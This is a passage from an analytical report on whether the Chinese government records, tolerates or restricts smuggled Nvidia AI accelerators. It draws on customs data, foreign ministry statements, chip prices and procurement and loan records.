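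A higher chance of a cap could also reverse the result, but in this example the chance would have to rise to nearly 50 percent. Beijing would probably know in advance that a cap was coming, since governments rarely negotiate arms-control-style limits without their own ministries knowing. It could wait until talks became serious to start counting. Waiting would also avoid the risk of a list leaking, which Beijing could not undo.

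The drawback of waiting is that evidence disappears. Resellers close, chips change hands and staff who remember a purchase move on, so *D* grows the longer Beijing waits. How fast it grows depends on whether China could build a register quickly from other records. If it could, counting later would cost little more than counting now, and Beijing could leave the chips unrecorded while keeping almost all of its later options.

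The planning value of recording the chips is also uncertain. Officials who want to direct scarce computing power to favored projects need to know where it is, but may not need to know how each chip arrived. A survey of total capacity by site would serve most planning purposes and reveal much less than a register of Nvidia chips by model. The figure of 1.59 million petaflops attributed to the National Data Administration suggests that officials already add up capacity in some form.

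### What officials have done and said

Before autumn 2025, Chinese customs officers made little effort to keep chips out if importers paid the tax they owed, according to the Financial Times' October 2025 article *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper cites people with knowledge of the stricter checks that began that autumn but gives no separate source for the earlier practice, and customs did not respond to its request for comment. If this account is right, officials let valuable chips through despite the American ban and interfered only over tax.

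This is what one would expect of a government that gains from the trade, but it also created records, because an importer who pays tax at the border has to file a declaration. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled through Malaysia. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling by the end of 2025.

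Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a country, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with smuggling. Where smuggling does explain the difference, Chinese customs recorded servers that the exporting side did not. China's published statistics helped outsiders find the gap, which a government determined to hide the trade would hardly have wanted. This evidence does not rule out the weaker form of the view, that Beijing collects the individual entries but chooses not to identify the smuggled chips, add them up or acknowledge them.

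The foreign ministry's answers in late 2026 fit that view. When a reporter asked on 12 November about the H200 purchases at Northwestern Polytechnical University, Mao Ning replied, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," and then accused the US of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

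Three weeks later, on 3 December, Agence France-Presse asked Mao about a senior lawmaker's account that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China. "I'm not familiar with the specifics," she said, adding that China's position on US chip controls was consistent, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026* (2026). CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that Huang had just spent nearly 12 hours answering questions from members of Congress behind closed doors, where he acknowledged seeing reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred.

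Huang then told a public hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Hours later another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, Anews reports. In the remarks Anews quotes, he criticized the controls but did not say whether anyone was breaking them.

None of these answers confirms or denies that the chips are in China, but they are poor evidence of a policy of not knowing, because the ministry gives similar answers on many subjects. At the November press conference, Mao also said she was unaware of the situation when a reporter asked whether Megaspeed's former executive Alice Huang was in Beijing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ泡沫】中國外交部：美方應停止編造所謂間諜敘事、為科技封鎖尋找借口* (2026). Global Times' *China consistently opposes blockade and suppression* (2025) reports that in July 2025 another spokesperson, Lin Jian, declined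 to discuss Nvidia's plan to resume sales of the H20, saying that the ministry generally did not comment on companies' behavior. Washington had approved those sales, so Beijing had no smuggling to hide in that case.

There is also no public proof that the state organized the smuggling. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reporter cited a CNN report that US intelligence did not prove that Alice Huang had spied for Beijing. Mao referred the reporter to the ministry's earlier rejection of the spying allegation. The view that Beijing gains by not recording the chips requires only that Beijing saw an advantage in leaving them alone, not that it organized their arrival.

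### Theories of why a government might not look

Social scientists have studied why authorities avoid knowledge or leave laws unenforced, and why states usually want to know more. The sociologist Linsey McGoey writes about strategic ignorance, which means using ignorance to avoid responsibility or keep control. *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) and her book *The Unknowers* (2019) argue that ignorance can be an asset that people and institutions work to preserve. Her research includes drug regulation, where a regulator that acknowledges a danger may have to explain why it didn't act sooner.

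Like McGoey's regulators, Beijing has to decide what to do about the chips once it has a list of them, and other governments may ask why it does nothing. But those regulators answer to their own public for harm done to patients, while few people in China would blame officials for letting in useful computers that Washington wanted to keep out. Beijing would mostly be avoiding liability abroad, so the theory fits the foreign ministry better than customs.

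The political scientist Alisha Holland uses the term forbearance for cases where a government intentionally leaves a law unenforced and can change its mind later. *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017) examines street vending and squatting in Latin American cities, where politicians often tolerated offences by poor people because enforcement would lose them votes. Holland argues that researchers can distinguish forbearance from a state's inability to enforce its laws by checking whether enforcement varies with what politicians stand to gain.

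Holland's idea that leniency is revocable fits the Financial Times' account, since Chinese customs became much stricter once its instructions changed. But forbearance requires a law that officials choose not to enforce. Officials who knowingly ignored a false customs declaration were showing forbearance in her sense, while those who let in chips that an importer had declared truthfully and paid tax on were doing ordinary administrative work.

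In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott argued that modern states tend to do the opposite and try to make society legible, or easy for officials to read from a distance. They introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers to tax people, conscript them and control property. A register of AI chips would be a modern example, so Scott's argument suggests that Beijing would want one.

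A state might still choose not to keep a register if foreigners could read it. Recording the chips might make them legible to Washington as well as Beijing, and Washington has far more interest in punishing their owners. Scott also stressed that official simplifications leave out much of what local people know. A city government or data center manager may know exactly where a set of servers came from even though no national record shows it. The lack of a central list is therefore poor evidence that nobody in the Chinese state knows where the chips came from.

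### The parallel with Iranian oil

The Iranian oil trade shows that China can import large amounts of a US-sanctioned good while recording none in its official figures. Tanker-tracking companies such as Kpler and Vortexa estimated that China bought well over a million barrels a day of Iranian crude in 2025. Chinese customs statistics have listed no crude from Iran since mid-2022. Much of the oil goes to small independent refineries, and importers commonly declare it as Malaysian after a ship-to-ship transfer at sea. China's recorded crude imports from Malaysia have been more than twice what Malaysia produces.

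The chip trade closely resembles the oil trade in some ways. Beijing rejects the American restrictions on both, private middlemen carry much of the risk, and Malaysia features prominently in the paperwork. The oil trade also makes it harder to believe that such gaps are always accidents, because the false origin has stayed in the statistics for years even though journalists and foreign governments regularly question them.

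But China's import total still includes the oil, so Chinese planners know how much the country has bought. The statistics misstate only the oil's origin, which China refuses to acknowledge. The Malaysian server figures suggest that something similar happened with at least some chips, which arrived as declared imports with nothing to show that they had breached US rules.

The advantage of the false label is also modest. Outsiders can follow tankers by satellite, and in 2025 the US Treasury began to sanction individual Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. It could name them without help from Chinese customs. Smuggled chips are much easier to hide than tankers, so silence about them may protect buyers better. The chips would also be harder to count later. Refineries use up their oil within weeks, so nobody is likely to ask Beijing how much of the 2025 supply remains, but a chip from 2025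 could still count toward a cap several years later.

### Indifference as a simpler explanation

Officials could behave this way without having decided to avoid knowing about the chips. Chinese law gives them no reason to ask whether an import breaches American rules, and no ministry has the job of listing accelerators. Officials who never open an inquiry into B200s may simply have other work to do. Customs officers, for example, have to collect taxes and look for goods that China itself restricts.

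The lenient customs checks reported by the Financial Times and the foreign ministry's stock replies are about equally likely whether Beijing is concealing the trade or is indifferent to it. The published Malaysian figures fit indifference somewhat better, since officials trying to conceal the trade would have had reason to withhold or disguise them. The change in autumn 2025 also fits indifference better, because officials seem to have begun strict customs checks once Beijing had a domestic reason to discourage Nvidia's chips. The Iranian oil figures fit concealment better, because they show Beijing tolerating a false record that is useful to it.

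The incentive argument therefore supports the claim that Beijing had little reason to count the chips better than the claim that it chose not to. Both could also be true at different times. Officials may not have considered counting the chips in 2023 because nobody had raised the question, and then seen the advantages of not having a count once American investigations made the trade notorious.

Whether Beijing was merely indifferent to recording the chips or deliberately avoided it would matter if it later wanted to count them. If it was indifferent, agencies would hold scattered records, and a clear order from the top might be enough to combine them. If it avoided records deliberately, officials might have dropped questions from forms, kept sensitive purchases out of official systems or taught companies not to volunteer information. The records would then be least complete where smuggled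 chips were most common.

That pattern would be good evidence of intent if someone could observe it. A government that surveyed Ascends and legally imported H20s in detail but skipped B200s in the same buildings would be hard to describe as merely indifferent. It would also suggest intent if a form stopped asking for chip models after a smuggling scandal, or if a local official was reprimanded for compiling a list. If Beijing had no detailed record of any accelerators, including Huawei's, lack of interest would be the more likely explanation.

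No published account of customs practice or foreign ministry statements describes a central instruction not to record the chips, which would be the most direct evidence for this view. Orders about Nvidia's chips do sometimes become public. The Financial Times, for example, reported that China's internet regulator told technology companies in September 2025 to stop ordering and testing Nvidia's products. But an instruction not to keep records would probably reach fewer people than an order to stop buying, and officials who already understood their superiors' preference wouldn't need it in writing.

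## The view that Beijing now wants the inflow stopped

The order to stop buying and testing Nvidia's products was one step in a Chinese campaign against American accelerators that began in July 2025. Taken at face value, the campaign is evidence against the incentive argument. It suggests that Beijing sees Nvidia's chips as a danger and wants fewer of them in the country, however they arrive. If so, officials would have little reason to protect buyers of smuggled chips, and the lack of a count would be a by-product of a trade they were trying to end.

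### The case against dependence

A country that builds its AI industry on American chips can lose its supply whenever the US government changes its policy. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and three months later agreed to let sales resume. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 in November 2026, a few months after the first deliveries. Smuggled chips are no safer, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted servers and American agents have a good opportunity to tamper with a machine that passes through several middlemen. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* mentions reports from 2025 that the US was adding tracking devices to AI hardware bound for China.

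The other argument is that smuggled Nvidia servers replace orders for Chinese ones. But Chinese chipmakers could not have filled many of those orders in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and the transcript's figure for Huawei's 2026 capacity, about 750,000 chips, is half of Epoch AI's estimate.

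If Huawei can sell everything it makes, a smuggled server costs it little revenue today. Smuggling hurts Huawei more by delaying software for its Ascend chips, because developers who can still get Nvidia's chips have less reason to rewrite their code. Huawei needs that code to be ready by the time it has more chips to sell.

### From the H20 dispute to the port inspections

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged back doors (hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down) in the H20. This is the best documented of the measures because the CAC announced the summons itself. The CAC cited American proposals to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the CAC published no technical evidence of any. The timing suggests that security was not the only motive, because Washington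 had agreed about two weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume.

State media then called the H20 unsafe and outdated. By August, officials had cited security concerns and told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to The Decoder. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s. Thousands of finished dies, the bare chips before packaging, sat unused at an American supplier.

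In mid-September, the CAC and other regulators went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to halt orders and tests of Nvidia products, the Financial Times reported. Reuters repeated the report in *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips* but said it could not immediately verify the account.

Customs officers then began strict checks at major ports for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. Washington did not object to these chips, so the inspections began as a way to make Chinese companies obey their own regulators.

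The claim that customs also targeted smuggled chips matters most for this view, but the evidence for it is weaker. It comes from one unnamed source, who told the Financial Times that officials had extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch high-end chips that breached US controls. Later accounts were less cautious. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* describes officials as focused on keeping smuggled chips out of Chinese data centers, although it relies on the same Financial Times article.

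In November 2025 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Beijing had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Such an order would affect smuggled chips as much as legal ones, because it applies to foreign chips however they entered the country. But it did not stop privately funded data centers from using either.

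### How many H200s arrived

The H200 is a harder test of this view than the H20, because it is a much better chip and Washington was willing to allow its sale. After President Trump announced this in December 2025, officials in Beijing held emergency meetings. One proposal would have made companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the state planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for.

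Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February. Chinese officials told customs to block them, and by May had added a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, to the block, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

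In August, the Financial Times reported the first sizeable deliveries, of about 10,000 H200s each to ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the NDRC has to approve every purchase, and that regulators want companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips off the mainland and are directing them to put the chips in Hong Kong.

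A later account, Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026), describes the licensing records that a House committee released in November. Another, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carries a Reuters investigation of where the chips were.

| Stage | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips for which sellers sought US licenses, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | US licensing records |
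| Chips that Washington approved in that period | 879,868 | US licensing records |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, autumn 2026 | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| H200 purchases that Beijing might approve, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report |
| H200s that large internet companies obtained | About 10,000 each for "several" companies | One unnamed person |

If "several" means three to five companies, they received 30,000 to 50,000 chips, or 3 to 6 percent of the number Washington approved. The total could be somewhat higher, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips. Some may have been other models, and some could still be in Hong Kong warehouses, so the total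 on the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands.

Beijing's refusal to accept the chips explains most of the gap. The two governments disagreed about the conditions of sale in early 2026, but by autumn several hundred thousand chips were reportedly waiting just across the border. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Hong Kong could not put the chips to work either. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, while all of the territory's data centers together have about 581.

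The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal 600,000 H100e, about nine-tenths of Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. If the report is right, Beijing kept nearly as much computing power off the mainland as smugglers had brought in over several years. That is strong evidence that it is willing to forgo a lot of computing power to limit its dependence on Nvidia, at least when the chips are legal and officials know about them in advance. It might also have been holding out for better chips or easier terms, though no published account establishes that.

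The stockpile may also have created a new kind of smuggling. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If some came from the licensed stock in Hong Kong, the people who moved them may have broken Chinese import restrictions as well as the conditions of the American licenses. Chinese customs would then have a clearer reason to pursue them than to pursue an importer who broke only American rules.

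### Whether the campaign reduced smuggling

If the port inspections had cut off smuggled chips, their price in China should have risen soon afterwards. The best price series is for a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, which Washington has never allowed into China. The first two prices in the table come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), and the third comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The October price comes from CNA and is for Blackwell servers in general. The last comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

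| Date | Price in China, in yuan | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million | Chinese port inspections |
| April 2026 | About 7 million | US charges in the Supermicro case |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million | Chinese block on H200s; new US guidance on sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad |
| End of October 2026 | More than 20 million | Growing scrutiny of Nvidia and its customers |
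| Early December 2026 | About 22 million | US rule on rented computing power |

The price in late 2025 is the most informative. A B300 server then cost about $500,000 in the United States, so the Chinese price was only about 15 percent higher. Nvidia had begun shipping the B300 that September, and there is no price from before the inspections for comparison. Still, such a small markup a few months into a serious crackdown suggests that smugglers were getting servers through without much trouble.

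The markup reached about 80 percent by April. The Standard's industry sources attributed the shortage to American enforcement, above all the Supermicro charges in March. Chinese policy may have contributed later. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links the June prices to both the crackdown and a customs freeze. It reports that a server with five-year-old A100s cost up to $82,000, three times its earlier price.

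Demand was rising too. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the text processed by AI worldwide grew from 5 to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. Prices alone can't show whether smugglers brought in fewer chips in 2026 or more buyers were competing for the same number.

The trade continued. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found that buyers in Shenzhen in late November could get restricted chips by asking the right person, at up to $3.4 million a server. But supply was tight. According to Freedom Bunker, one Shenzhen reseller said he had long been out of B300s to sell or rent and could offer only H200s, H100s and A100s.

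There is little sign of punishment inside China. In September 2026 Shenzhen customs, which polices the border with Hong Kong, published its results for the past three years. *深圳海关三年查获走私行为立案1.9万余起* (Wang, 2026) reports that customs opened more than 1,800 criminal cases and 19,000 other smuggling cases and seized 2,177 kilograms of drugs. The summary mentions no AI chips. In July, Hong Kong officers found 225,000 electronic chips in a car about to cross to Shenzhen, but Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) values the load at about $790,000. That is roughly $3.50 a chip, so they cannot have been accelerators.

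No mainland seizure or prosecution over smuggled accelerators appears to have been widely publicized, while American and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought several large cases. Chinese customs may have quietly turned shipments away, and the authorities would gain little from publicizing a trial that helped American investigators. But a government that wanted to deter smugglers would normally want them to hear about arrests. The evidence that China is seriously trying to stop smuggled chips is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it restricts legal ones.

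### How Beijing could want both

The two views of Beijing are compatible if different parts of the government want different things. The CAC has led the pressure on companies to stop buying, citing security. The NDRC has to weigh support for Chinese chipmakers against the needs of Chinese AI developers, and its small H200 quotas look like a compromise between them. Customs follows orders from above, while local governments want tenants for the computing centers they have paid for. No published account describes an open quarrel between these bodies, so the conflict is an inference from their responsibilities.

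Not all state institutions treat Nvidia's chips as a threat. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the purchase is tiny, but it fits the public university records from earlier years. It also came while the NDRC was holding back hundreds of thousands of H200s.

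A united government could also have reason to restrict weaker legal chips while sparing stronger smuggled ones. An average Huawei chip made in 2026 has about four times the peak speed of an H20, but a B200 has nearly four times the peak speed of that Huawei chip. If Beijing blocks an H20, a Chinese company can replace it relatively easily, and a Chinese chipmaker may win the order. Blocking a B200 deprives China of far more computing power. Peak speed understates how useful the H20 is, but the gap between the H20 and the B200 is still large.

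The gray market also protects Chinese chipmakers in a way that legal imports would not. At 22 million yuan, a B300 server costs two and a half to four times as much in China as in the United States. The markup works like a very high tariff, except that middlemen collect it instead of the state. A company that can do its work on Ascend chips has a strong reason to use them, and only those that badly need Nvidia's hardware will pay the smugglers' price.

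The H200 fits this logic only in part. The Information reported in July that officials would allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running them. That is consistent with admitting foreign chips only where domestic ones fall short. But the H200 is faster than anything Huawei makes, so if performance were the only concern, Beijing should have let in many more. Its refusal suggests that officials also worry about scale. Several hundred thousand legal chips could bring a generation of developers back to Nvidia, while a much smaller and more expensive supply from smugglers probably would not.

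Beijing's handling of another large order may show which explanation is better. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US rules, for over $35 billion. If Beijing lets them in, it is very unlikely to be excluding weaker legal chips on principle. If it blocks them while B300s stay on sale in Shenzhen, the case for selective tolerance will be much stronger.

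### After the rule on rented compute

Until November 2026, Beijing could restrict imports knowing that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Thailand. The new American rule prevents much of that renting. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Chips inside China have become more valuable, so a Chinese crackdown on smuggling would now hurt the country's AI companies more than it would have a year earlier.

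The rule has also strengthened the argument for independence. Companies that relied on rented chips have just learned how quickly Washington can take them away. Freedom Bunker reports that large Chinese technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and two other domestic suppliers, Enflame and Alibaba's T-Head. The Standard (2026) reports that Huawei says its next accelerator will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. But Huawei can't quickly make enough chips to replace the lost capacity.

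The rule seems to have had little effect on street prices so far. Freedom Bunker links the 22 million yuan price to the rule, but sellers were already asking more than 20 million by the end of October, over two weeks before the rule came out. The effect on rental prices inside China is clearer. One reseller said the rate for B300s had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November.

Smugglers may soon have more chips to buy. Data center operators in Southeast Asia have begun selling B300 systems that they had intended for Chinese customers, and others must soon obtain licenses or stop serving those customers. A server that costs $1 million abroad and $3 million in China leaves about $2 million for transport, bribes and profit. But Nvidia has told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and its planned location checks could make diversion riskier.

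Beijing could relieve the shortage more safely by letting in the H200s stored in Hong Kong, if American license terms still allow it. That would give Chinese developers a large supply of legal chips and undercut smugglers' prices for older models, but it would also add to the dependence on foreign chips that Beijing has spent more than a year trying to reduce. If Beijing keeps the H200s out and makes no visible effort to stop the B300s, smugglers will become more important to Chinese developers, whatever officials say about foreign hardware.

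## The view that Beijing already holds most of the records

Both views so far assume that Beijing has no count of the smuggled chips, but they disagree about why. A third view is that Beijing already holds most of the records it would need for a count. Chinese universities publish many of their purchases, importers file customs declarations, and developers tell local officials what they plan to install. If these records cover most of the chips, Beijing just hasn't added them up.

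### Why a government may have no figure

A government may publish no figure because nobody collected the information, because agencies collected it but never combined it, or because officials combined it but didn't release the total. Outsiders see no figure in any of these cases, but the work needed to publish one differs greatly. If nobody has collected the information, officials have to visit data centers or question owners. If agencies hold it in separate files, officials can match the files. If a ministry already has the total, it only has to release it.

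A register needs each chip's type, quantity, owner and location. The table shows how many of these facts a typical record contains.

| Record | Type | Quantity | Owner | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public procurement notice | Usually | Usually | Usually | Buyer's address only |
| Loan or lease filing | In the best-known case | In the best-known case | Borrower or leasing company | In the best-known case |
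| Import declaration | Server model, if truthful | Yes | Importer, who may resell | Destination district |
| Published customs totals | No | Value of all servers | No | No |
| Data center approval | Planned chips | Planned number | Developer | Yes |
| Survey of computing capacity | Not necessarily | Total speed | Site operator | Yes |
| Broker's private sale | Seller's files, if any | Seller's files, if any | Seller's files, if any | Rarely |

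### Purchases by universities and institutes

Procurement notices are the easiest of these records to check because public buyers post them online. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. Buyers often bundled the chips into much larger orders and used sellers that Nvidia had not authorized.

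One buyer of restricted chips, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also helps the industry ministry, MIIT, measure China's computing power. CAICT is a state-owned institute under the ministry and regularly publishes studies of the country's capacity. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, it bought four A100s from a subsidiary of the technology group Tsinghua Unigroup for a communications management platform.

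Other entries in the same document are less informative. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s, but its tender had not yet led to a contract. Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server, but no chip is listed in the entry.

Reporters have found more purchases. The notice for Northwestern Polytechnical University's two H200s, which the foreign ministry said it was not aware of, lists Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as the supplier and the university's management school as the user, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. The notice gives little information about where the supplier got them. Reuters also found that Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September 2026 for $115,500 and that Beihang University bought four A800s in April for $73,400. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025, according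 to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

Northwestern Polytechnical, Beihang and Harbin belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that MIIT oversees. Chinese public institutions have to keep ledgers of their assets and report those assets to the bodies that oversee them. MIIT could therefore probably find these chips in the universities' accounts without asking a private company or a smuggler.

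Local governments have also tried to buy many more chips. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, carried in NDTV's *Explained* (2025), found that a company owned by Binhai county in Jiangsu had invited bids for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s. That is nearly seven times as many chips as C4ADS found, though a tender shows only what a buyer wanted.

A notice that lists a restricted chip doesn't prove that anyone smuggled it. Nvidia could sell the A100 to China until 2022, so a university that bought one in 2025 might have received old stock. Some H200s bought in 2026 may also have been sold under license, though Washington normally refuses licenses for universities on its blacklist.

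Some notices also hide what the buyer is getting. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. He found that they often described servers containing American accelerators as domestic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that researchers could identify some chips only from the listed specifications. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that official procurement data also conceal some buyers' names, which usually indicates a sensitive state body. The central government could presumably find out who those buyers were, but to correct a false description of the hardware, it would have to open the servers or see the suppliers' invoices.

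Rental contracts can also lead to the same chips being counted more than once. Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts for computing on Nvidia chips, including two for servers with eight H200s each. Those contracts identify the user of the chips but not necessarily the owner, since the supplier may itself be renting them. If three universities rent the same server in turn, a clerk who adds up the contracts will count 24 chips instead of eight.

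Most smuggled chips never appear in procurement notices. At the average rate in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, smugglers would have brought in about 150,000 chips in the six and a half months that C4ADS examined. C4ADS found fewer than one chip for every 2,500 in that estimate. It says its count almost certainly understates the trade, but even a count a hundred times larger would be less than 4 percent of the estimated total. Private technology companies probably bought many of the rest, and they don't have to publish their purchases.

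### Loans secured on servers

Private companies leave records when they borrow. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that two companies with Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed had submitted to Chinese regulators. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack with 72 Blackwell chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan, according to UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center*. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, had reported installing a GB200 server there and had borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company owned by an entity of the Shanghai government.

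The Shuoyao filing is the most complete public record of a restricted chip in China. It gives the type, quantity, owner and location. Bloomberg used the rack's serial number to trace it to its Taiwanese assembler, Gigabyte. Gigabyte then traced it to a Malaysian customer, which had received it as a sample unit in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and the customer had signed an agreement not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the rack.

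Lenders want this level of detail because they may have to seize the equipment if the borrower doesn't pay. China's central bank also oversees a national online register of loans secured on movable property, which has covered equipment since 2021. It is unclear whether Bloomberg's documents came from that register. But if many owners of smuggled servers have borrowed against them, a search of the register for Nvidia model names could find servers that don't appear in any procurement notice. It would miss servers that were never pledged to a lender, and a large company like Alibaba can buy many with its own cash.

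### Customs declarations and the Malaysian mismatch

Customs probably has records of far more smuggled chips than any other agency. An international shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, as one country's export and another's import, and economists call a comparison of the two entries mirror statistics. For servers shipped from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion in imports while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports.

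Freight, insurance and timing are too small to explain the gap. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. Even if those costs added 10 percent to Malaysia's figure, it would rise by only $60 million. Timing also matters little, because a server that leaves by air in December will normally arrive by early January, and the comparison covers two full years.

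Customs classification could matter more. The Federal Reserve (2026) places Nvidia's DGX server under code 8471.50 and its HGX server under 8471.80, although both can contain eight of the same chips. If Malaysian exporters and Chinese importers chose different codes, comparing their records under one code would show a mismatch even if nobody had hidden anything. The codes also cover ordinary computers and parts, so some of the $3.8 billion may be unrelated to AI.

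The rules on origin are another possible cause. China's import statistics list goods by the country that made them, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sent servers to a Hong Kong dealer who sold them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia would record exports to Hong Kong and China would record imports from Malaysia, without either country misreporting the trade. Checking Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong would be a simple test, since they would have to be unusually large to account for the missing $3.2 billion.

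The same rule complicates the smuggling explanation. A server made in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese, so if correctly declared it would add nothing to the Malaysian mismatch. Many of the servers in Malaysia come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Smuggling could explain the mismatch only if Malaysian factories assembled the diverted servers or importers falsely declared them as Malaysian.

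Mismatches also arise because traders lie. The New York Fed (2026) attributes part of the gap between American and Chinese trade figures to underreported US imports from China, and finds that the gap grew by $25 billion in a single year. American importers can save on tariffs by underreporting. In the Malaysian case, the missing entries are on the exporter's side, and exporters there have had a strong reason to lie since 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American chips.

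Malaysian customs has caught some AI servers that shippers had declared as other goods. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" in transit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they seized another 30, worth about $12.2 million, which the shipper had called electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If those servers had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have shown them as servers.

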